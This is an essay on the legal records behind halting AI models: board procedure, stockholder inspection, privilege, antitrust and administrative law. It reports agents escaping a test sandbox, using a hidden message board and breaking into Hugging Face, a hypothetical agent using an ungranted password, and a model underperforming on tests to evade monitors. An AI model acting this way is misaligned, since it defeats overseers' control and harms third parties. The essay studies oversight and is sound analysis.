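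The second decision is easy to neglect once the danger seems to have passed. If nobody reviews a 72-hour suspension, it becomes an indefinite halt that the body never decided on, and the business judgment rule protects only decisions. The body therefore needs a rule for what happens when it misses the deadline. Letting the suspension lapse can bring a dangerous system back on because two directors were travelling, while letting it continue means an officer can keep a product off the market by avoiding a meeting. The safest rule is probably to keep the system off but pass the decision to the full board, with a new deadline of a day or two.

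### The first-hour note

The officer who suspends the system should record the time, the power they are using, the warning and who gave it, what nobody knows yet, what stops and what keeps running, any narrower option they rejected, and when the suspension ends. All of this fits in an email. A hypothetical one might read:

> 3 March, 14:20 UTC. Under the board's delegation of 12 January, I am suspending the coding agent's network access for 72 hours. At 13:55 the on-call engineer told me that the agent had logged in to a customer's server with a password nobody gave it. We don't know where it got the password or whether it has done this elsewhere. The chat product stays on. I considered cutting off only that customer, but that wouldn't help if others are affected. The safety committee will review this on 5 March at 10:00.

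An officer will most want to leave out the sentence about what the company doesn't know, but it may be the most useful one. The committee can see from it what to find out by 5 March. Even if the customer did leave the password in a shared file, the email still describes a reasonable decision.

The officer will remember more the next day and should put it in a second note with that day's date. A late note is fine if it carries its true date. Company secretaries usually write minutes after the meeting, and judges expect that. File metadata and mail servers often reveal when a backdated memo was really written, and a judge who finds one has reason to doubt the other records. Backdating can also turn an honest mistake about a model into evidence of bad faith. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

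OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a change log that lists the date and content of each revision since the model's release. An oversight body could keep a similar log for its own papers.

### Decisions made in advance

A board can do much of its deliberating before anything goes wrong by deciding which warnings justify a suspension, who may order one and how long it lasts. The papers from that meeting then support the brief record an officer writes when ordering a suspension.

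OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such a threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning.

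The framework also has a fast track for dangers that develop quickly. The group processes the report urgently, and its chair works with OpenAI's leaders on an immediate response. The leaders can act without the group, so a slow review cannot block a halt. But the fast track sets no deadline in hours and no default length for a pause. A company copying it should add both.

A delegation to an officer should name a substitute, list the systems it covers and set a maximum length for a suspension. It should also bar the officer from renewing a suspension alone, because repeated three-day suspensions could otherwise keep a model off for a year. These limits also help the officer, since a short suspension that stays within them would be hard to call grossly negligent.

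Delaware law lets a board move quickly. Directors can meet by phone or video. A director who attends without objecting to the lack of notice generally waives the right to notice, and can also waive it in writing, even after the meeting. The bylaws can allow safety meetings on a few hours' notice.

Under section 141(f) of the Delaware Code, a board or committee can also act without meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically, so one member who is asleep or opposed can prevent this. A written consent contains no record of discussion, so the directors should attach the officer's note and hold a call soon afterwards. The same section lets a director sign a consent that takes effect when a specified event happens, up to 60 days later. A committee could in principle sign a suspension now that starts if a certain test result comes in. It would have to renew the consent every 60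 days, and a stockholder might ask how the members informed themselves about a result that did not exist yet.

Section 110 permits emergency bylaws that relax quorum requirements, but it was written for events such as an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or an epidemic. A company should not count on a judge treating its misbehaving model as a similar emergency.

### How clinical trials do it

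Medical researchers have long had to decide whether to stop something valuable on incomplete evidence. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review results during the trial and recommend whether the sponsor, the company or agency responsible, should continue, change or stop it. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that US regulations require such a committee in only one narrow class of research. The US regulator's latest advice, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is a draft.

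The committee works under a charter. CTTI, a partnership that publishes advice on running trials, recommends that the sponsor and the committee agree on it before the first patient enrols. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024), the charter should cover the committee's membership, meetings, planned analyses and confidentiality. A sponsor that dislikes a recommendation then cannot easily claim that the committee invented its procedure to reach that result.

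Data monitoring committee meetings have open and closed parts. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* describes an opening session with the sponsor, a closed session in which the committee and an independent statistician discuss the data and agree on a recommendation, and a final session in which the sponsor hears the recommendation, which it also receives in writing. The committee sees results for each treatment group, but the sponsor normally does not. An AI safety committee could copy most of this by questioning managers, meeting without them, and then calling them back to hear the recommendation.

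The membership rules would be harder to copy. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) reports that members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no strong views on the treatment that might keep them from reviewing the data objectively. The rule on opinions is stricter than Delaware law, and most people who know enough to judge an advanced AI model probably have strong opinions about AI.

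Stopping rules limit the false alarms that come from checking data repeatedly. A committee that keeps checking will eventually see an alarming difference that is due to chance. If it checks five times and uses the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A common remedy, the O'Brien-Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence early in the trial. With five checks, the difference at the first must be so large that chance would produce it about five times in a million. By the last check, the standard is about 4%. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it early for benefit, and they treat the rule as non-binding guidance.

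The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how much such a committee can matter. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. In April 1989, on the monitoring committee's advice, the researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final results, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

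The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, because they did not yet have evidence of harm. They stopped that part early too, in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it. The narrower halt of 1989 was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and the researchers found the harm from moricizine because they kept monitoring.

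An AI developer rarely has a placebo group, so it will seldom get evidence this clean. A monitoring committee can also only recommend a halt, which the sponsor can refuse, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can require one. But a sponsor that refuses has the written recommendation in its files and would have to explain its refusal.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows what can happen without a working emergency procedure. The models were working as agents on a cybersecurity test, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

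| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance apparently did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders linked suspicious activity to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
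| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, then repaired and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders of the response were not aware of the message board | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 19 July | A new alert led back to the same test | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
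| 20–21 July | Evidence connected the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, then the public |
| 25 July | The investigation had identified the main model involved | Stopped all training and use of that model |

The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders of the next response, eight days later, did not. If the June responders had left a note where the July team would look, that team might have asked harder questions before restarting the tests. Instead it fixed the faults it had found, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July. Anyone restarting a system should first ask what it has been doing, as well as whether the latest fault is fixed.

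The public account of the June decision gives a conclusion but no reason for it and no date for reviewing it. It also leaves unclear who decided. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" this. The staff may have had a good reason, since the test asked models to attack software and activity that looked like an attack might have seemed normal. If they recorded this reason, OpenAI has not published it.

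If no warning reached OpenAI's directors, a stockholder probably could not accuse them of ignoring a red flag. The officers responsible for security deal more directly with the problem.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

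OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said they "should have" done so, which is the wording a plaintiff would quote.

In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since reversed that default with a 30-minute rule, under which responders should stop the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

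OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on call on 27 June had one.

### The slowdown of Astra

The second case went better, although its public record also has gaps. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks, but its posts do not give the start or end date. By early August, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

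On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The company made the two-week pause public on 18 August.

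On 28 August, the company restarted its largest training run, which it had also held back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, four weeks after the first finding.

Much of this follows the two-stage pattern. OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier. It acted when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and stopped only the work that fell short of the new requirements. It then gathered more evidence before confirming the finding. It also published evidence that did not favour release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor.

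OpenAI's explanations for the pause and the new safeguards varied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of Astra's capabilities. By September it was describing the two-week pause as a step taken after the incident to harden its training systems. These statements can all be true if OpenAI had planned the work earlier and the incident made it urgent. A dated note from the first day of the pause would show whether this happened. The date of the Astra finding also varies. "Last night" on 7 August means 6 August, but OpenAI later gave the date as 7 August.

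It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified Critical-level safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised those controls, because it had promised to update the framework before any model reached this level and did not. OpenAI could reply that its August posts specified the safeguards, as the framework requires. But a company that writes a standard after the model has arrived can more easily fit it to what the company already wants to do.

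The four posts that announced the finding, the pause, the restart and the release don't name the person who decided or mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The public can read the reasons for releasing Astra in some detail but doesn't know who weighed them. The framework requires OpenAI to document the advisory group's reasoning, so the company may have a good internal record.

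### Do fixed triggers cause needless halts?

Any trigger based on tests will sometimes give a false alarm. If a company runs 50 independent tests a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Competition makes an unnecessary halt more harmful. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe.

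That is a serious argument against long halts but a much weaker one against a three-day suspension. Over three days, suspending the hypothetical model that earns $20 million a week would cost about $8.6 million. If an alarm has only a 10% chance of being real, and a real fault has a 5% chance of causing a $2 billion incident within those three days, the expected loss from leaving the model on is $10 million. The suspension is therefore worth its cost even though nine out of ten such alarms are false. A three-week suspension would cost $60 million, much of it wasted if engineers could have discovered the false alarm in the first few days. A company should expect some false alarms, and short suspensions with a firm review date make them affordable.

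People can also game a trigger. A product team might put off a test until after launch, or argue about how many systems count as "many". Someone outside that team should decide when to run the tests, and a named engineer or any two committee members should be able to call a review without a test result.

The model might also avoid the trigger by deliberately underperforming on tests. Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. In such cases, the Preparedness Framework has OpenAI either find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

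A trigger works best if it requires a decision but does not dictate the result. When a model crosses the threshold, the officer either suspends it or records the reasons for not doing so, and the committee reviews that choice by a fixed date. OpenAI's framework already leaves room for judgement, since it treats test scores as indications and lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh all the evidence. Some officers will misuse the freedom to leave a model on, but they will have to sign their reasons. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June could still have let the test run, but they would have had to send their reviewers a written explanation.

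## Who can obtain the record and sue on it?

If an officer signs a reason for leaving a model running, a stockholder's lawyer may later read it. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect some company documents before they sue, which helps them find the specific facts a derivative complaint needs. In March 2025 Delaware enacted SB 21, which narrowed this right mainly to the board's formal papers. Customers have no such right and usually see a company's files only after suing it.

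### What a stockholder can inspect

The stockholder sends a written demand under oath and states a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing and valuing one's shares both qualify. The amended statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the demand to describe the purpose and the documents sought with "reasonable particularity". If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

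Judges enforce the formal requirements for an inspection demand. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* warns that stockholders can lose the inspection if they fail to verify the final version of the demand or sue before the five-day waiting period ends.

A stockholder who wants to inspect a company's records to investigate wrongdoing needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court held 3–2 that a judge could consider anonymous sources and evidence that emerged after the stockholder demanded the records. A news story in which unnamed employees describe executives overruling a safety team could therefore help a stockholder obtain a company's records. The cost of a halt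 would probably not be enough by itself, because it does not suggest wrongdoing.

What the stockholder must prove depends on the documents:

| Documents sought | What the stockholder must show |
|---|---|
| Listed records, including board and committee minutes, papers given to the board for its actions, bylaws and recent financial statements | A proper purpose, and records "specifically related" to it |
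| Substitutes for missing minutes or financial statements | Also that the company lacks the originals, and that the substitutes are "necessary and essential" to the purpose |
| Anything else, such as emails, texts and officers' files | Also a compelling need, and clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential |

Zeberkiewicz, who helped draft the amendments, and Mammarella (2025) confirm that emails and text messages fall into the last group. Formal records already offered some protection before 2025. In a 2019 case about the software company Palantir, the Delaware Supreme Court said that a company that documented its actions in minutes and resolutions would probably not have to produce emails. Duane Morris explains that Palantir had to produce them because it lacked formal records of the events in question.

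The list covers papers given to the board "in connection with actions taken". If directors hear a warning about a model and do not vote, the company might argue that the list doesn't cover the briefing. A recorded vote to leave the model on would make the briefing easier to inspect. That helps directors who studied the briefing.

The list also includes agreements made under section 122(18), the 2024 amendment on stockholder consent. That section probably covers the OpenAI nonprofit's unpublished contract with the company. If it does, an OpenAI stockholder with a proper purpose could probably inspect the contract. The minutes of the nonprofit's safety committee would be harder to get, because section 220 covers the records of a company's own board and its subsidiaries but not those of an organisation that controls it. A stockholder could still ask for anything the committee had sent to the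 company's board. The attorneys general have separate powers to seek information from the nonprofit.

Directors have wider access to the record than stockholders do. A director who opposed a halt can normally read everything the majority read, so the majority should not expect to keep its reasons from that director.

### How courts have applied SB 21

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the constitutional challenge to SB 21's new protections for deals with controlling stockholders, including deals made before the law passed. The court noted that the case did not involve the law's changes to section 220, so the ruling left those in force but untested.

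Most of the early guidance on the inspection rules comes from magistrates, whose reports a Chancery judge can review. One of the first rulings, in December 2025, concerned which records a stockholder needed to value shares (Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026)). Later that month, Magistrate Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc.*, dealt with a company that seemed to have no minutes. Unation's chairman had kept financial information from its chief executive, Robert Moran, who resigned and demanded the files. The company never sent a lawyer to court. Wright inferred that some or all of the core records did not exist and ordered Unation to produce their "functional equivalent".

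Wright defined an equivalent record as documents that, alone or together, contain substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. If a board halted a model on an emergency call and nobody wrote minutes, a stockholder could argue that the chat messages from that night are equivalent to minutes.

A board with thin minutes may be better protected than one with none. Stockholders of Dayforce, a payroll software company, demanded its files after it agreed to a $12.3 billion sale in August 2025. The company's statement to stockholders described discussions in three private board sessions, but the minutes recorded only that the sessions took place. In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.*, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) found that such gaps helped establish a credible basis for suspicion. But Mitchell refused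 to make Dayforce produce emails and notes, because the stockholders had not proved that such records existed or were essential. Dayforce had to produce the financial forecasts its board had reviewed. An AI company should likewise expect to produce any test report its directors saw before a halt.

Stockholders can still meet the higher standard. A week after the Dayforce report, Mitchell ordered CNI to produce extra valuation records in *Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc.* An expert had testified that a reliable valuation was impossible without them. A stockholder challenging a halt might call an engineer to explain why a particular test log was indispensable. CNI also had to pay part of the stockholder's legal fees because it twice promised to produce its bylaws and did not.

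Inaccurate minutes may be worse than thin ones. In June 2026 Wright ordered Paramount to produce board emails and texts about the departure of three members of the committee negotiating its sale. InvestmentNews' *Chicago pension funds win Delaware order over Paramount-Skydance merger files* (2026) reports that the company maintained nobody had removed them, although its former controlling stockholder had told The New York Times that she pushed out four directors. The old rules still govern demands made by 17 February 2025, possibly including this one, so the ruling is an uncertain guide to newer cases. But if members of a safety committee resigned during a dispute over a halt and the minutes gave a false reason, stockholders could use the same argument to seek the company's emails and texts.

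### What happens when papers are missing

A missing document can count against directors even if nobody finds their emails. Duane Morris' *Yet Another Minute About Minutes* (2020) describes *Hughes v. Hu*, in which a company had agreed that any requested record it did not produce either did not exist or was privileged. The judge then inferred that an event had not happened if it would normally have left a document and the company produced none. Where the minutes mentioned a presentation that nobody could produce, he inferred that the directors had never reviewed one. He also doubted that the audit committee, which had not met for almost a year, could have done all its work in fifty minutes.

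Minutes recording that a board "reviewed the evaluation report" are therefore weak evidence if nobody kept the report. Under SB 21, the inference should still apply to minutes and board papers, because stockholders can demand them. The inference is weaker for emails, which a company may now often withhold.

The amendments also give companies a reason to produce a full set of papers. A company can require the stockholder to agree that everything the company produces counts as part of any later complaint. If the complaint then quotes one frightening sentence from a safety report, the judge can also read the page where the directors asked about it, and may dismiss the case before anyone testifies. A careful debate held only by text message does not help at that stage if the company withheld the messages.

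If the suit proceeds, the ordinary rules on exchanging evidence apply, and section 220 does not limit them. The company may then have to hand over the emails. Officers should not assume that SB 21 will keep their chat messages private.

Some of the record may be dangerous to share. A company can redact material unrelated to the stockholder's purpose and impose reasonable confidentiality terms, but instructions for breaking a model's safeguards might well be related to that purpose. Directors rarely need those instructions to decide on a halt, so engineers can usually leave them out of the board's papers and describe the result instead.

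### What lawyer-client privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company refuse to produce confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court distinguished these communications, which are protected, from the facts they mention, which are not. A court can therefore ask an engineer what she saw the model do, even though it normally cannot make her reveal what she told the company's lawyer.

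Companies sometimes ask lawyers to commission an investigation, hoping to keep the findings secret. Two cases about data breaches suggest when this works. After hackers stole customers' card details in 2013, the retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another to inform its lawyers, and a federal judge let it withhold most of the material from the second. After a breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its existing security firm report to its lawyers. A court ordered the bank to hand over that report because the bank would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. An AI company that has a law firm issue its ordinary test results should expect the same outcome.

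The facts and the advice should therefore start in separate documents. Engineers can record in one memo that a model broke into three of 40 test servers, and lawyers can explain in another that suspending it without a day's notice might breach the company's contracts with hospitals. In the minutes, the secretary can record that directors received legal advice on customer contracts from 3.10 to 3.25 and put the substance in a separate privileged note. The company can then withhold the note without blacking out the safety discussion. Copying a lawyer on every engineering email does not turn a technical report into legal advice.

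Privilege can also stop directors from using their best evidence. Suppose they kept a model running because their lawyers thought the law allowed it, and a stockholder alleges bad faith. The directors may want to tell the judge about that advice, but they cannot use the favourable part as a defence and keep the rest secret. They may have to reveal related communications, such as an earlier memo in which the same lawyers were less confident. The board should decide early whether it might rely on the advice. If it might, someone should check that the advice answers the right question and that the lawyers knew all the facts.

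Directors who rely on the engineers' findings do not face this problem, which is another reason for the board to have a safety rationale that makes sense without the legal memo. Showing that memo to an outside evaluator may also waive privilege, even if the evaluator works in the company's offices.

Stockholders can sometimes obtain privileged documents if they show good cause. A federal appeals court recognised this exception in *Garner v. Wolfinbarger* (1970), reasoning that managers take legal advice for the ultimate benefit of stockholders. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted it in *Wal-Mart v. IBEW* (2014). The New York Times had reported that Walmart's Mexican subsidiary paid bribes and that senior executives stifled the company's investigation. A pension fund used section 220 to request the investigation's files, and the court ordered Walmart to produce them, including some privileged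 ones.

The court stressed that the exception is narrow. A judge considers how serious and credible the claim is, whether the stockholder can get the information elsewhere, and whether the request is specific. Advice about the lawsuit itself is much better protected than older advice about the events in dispute. A stockholder who merely thinks a halt was too cautious would have a weaker case for seeing the lawyers' memo than one with evidence that executives used lawyers to hide a breach of California's SB 53.

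In the Walmart case, the pension fund also obtained officers' files. SB 21 has made that part of the ruling harder to repeat, because the fund would now need clear and convincing evidence to get them. A legal memo in the board's own papers is on the statutory list, so the good-cause exception probably matters most for memos of that kind.

### Customers with a contract

A developer that relies on a suspension clause should have a short memo explaining how the reason for the halt fits the clause's wording, written before the halt if there is time. If the contract allows suspension only for "security threats" and the board halts a model because it gives bad medical advice, the clause may not apply, even if the halt is wise. Some clauses also require notice, so a log of when the company told each customer would also help.

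The reason given in the customer notice must also be the real one. A company that cites security but switched the model off to free computing power for a larger customer would probably be in breach, and its internal file would prove it.

Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million a year for a model that the developer suspends for three weeks. A proportionate refund would be about $115,000. The group might also claim $5 million for disrupted work, but contracts often exclude such losses or cap them at a year's fees. Courts in some states will not enforce a cap against gross negligence or intentional harm, so the customer may ask whether the developer knew that hospitals depended on the model and gave them time to switch. A note showing that someone considered the effect on the hospitals, and perhaps kept a limited service running, would help the developer.

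A board can also decide to break a contract for safety reasons and pay the damages, in which case it should record that it knew the likely cost. When a government orders the halt, as one did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026, the developer will usually cite the order as well.

### Investors who relied on a public statement

To prove securities fraud under the main federal rule, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, so a badly handled halt is not enough on its own. They must also show that they lost money because of the statement. The rule also covers private companies, including many AI developers, when they sell shares to investors.

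In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a fraud claim over those reports proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The memo helped the plaintiffs by showing what executives knew when Alphabet published the reports.

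An AI company could repeat this mistake by warning investors that its models "may" escape a test environment after one has already done so. It could also announce a December launch a week after its safety committee voted to delay it. Silence alone is usually not fraud under this rule, as the US Supreme Court held in 2024, but a half-truth can be. "We paused training to upgrade our systems" may mislead investors if the board ordered the pause mainly because of a break-in.

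Before publishing anything about a halt, the company should compare the draft with the minutes and the latest test results, and keep a signed note of the comparison. It should do the same when it lifts the halt. A plaintiff would look for variations like those in OpenAI's explanations of its two-week training pause.

Forecasts need particular care before a stock market listing. Federal law protects many listed companies that make honest forecasts with proper warnings, but the protection does not cover initial public offerings or companies that do not yet file public reports. An unlisted developer that promises a launch date therefore has less legal protection if it misses that date.

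### Developers that halt together

If several developers pause at once, customers or a competition authority may suspect an agreement to restrict supply. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover triple damages. Competitors may lawfully and independently make the same choice, and parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. But judges consider whether the behaviour would have made sense for a company acting alone. A costly pause could look suspicious because few companies want to lose customers to a rival that keeps going.

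The company's best defense is a dated record showing that it had its own reason to stop before it learned what its competitors would do. Its own test results are good evidence of this. Minutes in which directors agree to pause "provided the others do" suggest instead that the decision depended on competitors.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court would not accept that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would make a similar argument.

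Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett make the best-known proposal for joint halts in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause related work and notify the other developers, who would pause too. All would resume once they had adequate safeguards. The paper considers doing this through public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement, and treats antitrust law as a major obstacle.

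Of those four versions, a direct agreement carries the most antitrust risk. A shared auditor can keep competitors from exchanging sensitive information, but they would still have agreed to stop together. Public pressure leaves each company to decide for itself. A federal law requiring the pause would mostly remove the risk, and companies may generally lobby for one together. A public offer to pause if competitors do is harder to classify, because the US Federal Trade Commission has treated some public remarks aimed at rivals as invitations to collude.

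Official guidance is more reassuring about sharing warnings than about joint pauses. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In December 2024 they withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies planning a joint halt can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

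A developer can therefore probably tell a rival about a flaw their models share. The rival should record the technical warning, check it against its own model, and decide whether to halt, without discussing the length of the pause or its next release date with the developer.

### How detailed should minutes be?

Lawyers who favour short minutes have a better case than they did before 2025. Minutes record decisions, and a secretary who tries to summarise a technical argument may get it wrong. Directors may also stop asking naive questions if they expect to see them quoted in a complaint. In the Dayforce case, the company did not have to hand over its emails, even though its minutes only mentioned private sessions without describing them. Short minutes with good attachments can evidently be enough. *Another "Minute About Minutes"* (Renck, 2026) describes a second ruling from the same day, in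 which directors' testimony conflicted over whether they had discussed a matter. The judge found that they had, because it was on the agenda, a slide covered it, and the two-day meeting was not rushed.

The same two rulings also support keeping fuller minutes. Gaps in Dayforce's minutes helped stockholders pass the first test for inspection, and the other company needed a trial to establish what a sentence in its minutes might have settled. Sparse board records also helped the plaintiffs against Blue Bell and Boeing. Renck advises giving each subject detail in proportion to its importance, so a halt would need more than one line.

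Candid records do help plaintiffs when directors knew of a danger and ignored it. But in that situation thin minutes offer little safety, because the engineers' warnings will probably survive elsewhere. For directors who did deliberate, fuller minutes are the better choice. Most of the objections to them concern verbatim quotations and technical errors, and both are avoidable. A short-minute lawyer might write:

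> The board discussed the coding agent and resolved to suspend it.

A fuller version takes little longer to write:

> Dr Lee presented the attached test report for 20 minutes. Directors asked whether blocking network access alone would be enough. Dr Lee thought not, because the agent had found another route in three of 40 trials. The board suspended the agent until 16 March and asked for a fix by then. Ms Ortiz voted against, preferring the narrower restriction.

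The second version includes evidence against the board, namely that Ms Ortiz disagreed and that 37 trials found no other route. It also shows that the directors knew both facts. It doesn't quote anyone, and Dr Lee can check the numbers before the board approves the minutes.

Many secretaries discard their notes once the board has approved the minutes. This is normally lawful under a consistent policy, but a company must keep relevant material once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A halt that cuts off thousands of paying customers may create that expectation on the first day. The company should then save the notes and switch off automatic deletion in its chat systems. Google left automatic deletion on during its antitrust dispute with the game maker Epic, and in 2023 a judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

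## What record does a government need to order a halt?

A US agency generally needs a better record to order a halt than a company's board does. The business judgment rule protects directors who informed themselves and had a rational purpose, and a judge may believe their testimony about an unrecorded discussion. An agency has to show how it got from the evidence to its decision, normally using documents that existed when it acted.

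Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside. Courts usually decide these cases without a trial. The agency compiles the administrative record, and the two sides argue over whether the papers in it support the decision.

### Reasons given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Government lawyers therefore cannot defend a badly explained order with a better explanation they came up with after someone sued.

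The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department's acting head gave a short legal reason for ending DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children. Nine months later, after a judge had asked for a fuller explanation, her successor wrote a memo that added policy reasons, and the Court refused to consider them. An agency can explain its original reasons more fully, or it can make a new decision and defend that one. If a regulator suspends a model because of a cyberattack and learns a week later that the model also helps people make nerve agents, it should issue a second order based on the new danger.

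Agencies must also pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. When carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach, the regulators scrapped the whole requirement without considering whether to insist on airbags. The Supreme Court ruled against them. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A regulator that ordered a developer to switch off a whole model, without considering whether to switch off just one feature, could fail for much the same reason as the car regulators.

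The stated reasons must also be the real ones. Before the 2020 census, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross added a citizenship question and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents showed he had wanted the question since early in his term, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that officials may start with a preference but rejected this explanation as contrived.

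Independently of the APA, the Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away their liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing more procedure. In an emergency, officials can act first and hear objections afterwards.

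### Two posts and a four-page memo

All of these rules came up in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, which concerned a supply-chain designation and a ban on use, not a safety recall. The government did not claim that Anthropic's model, Claude, was endangering the public, and Anthropic was the party that wanted to restrict the model for safety reasons. The ruling is still useful for safety halts because the judge, Rita Lin, examined the government's record in detail.

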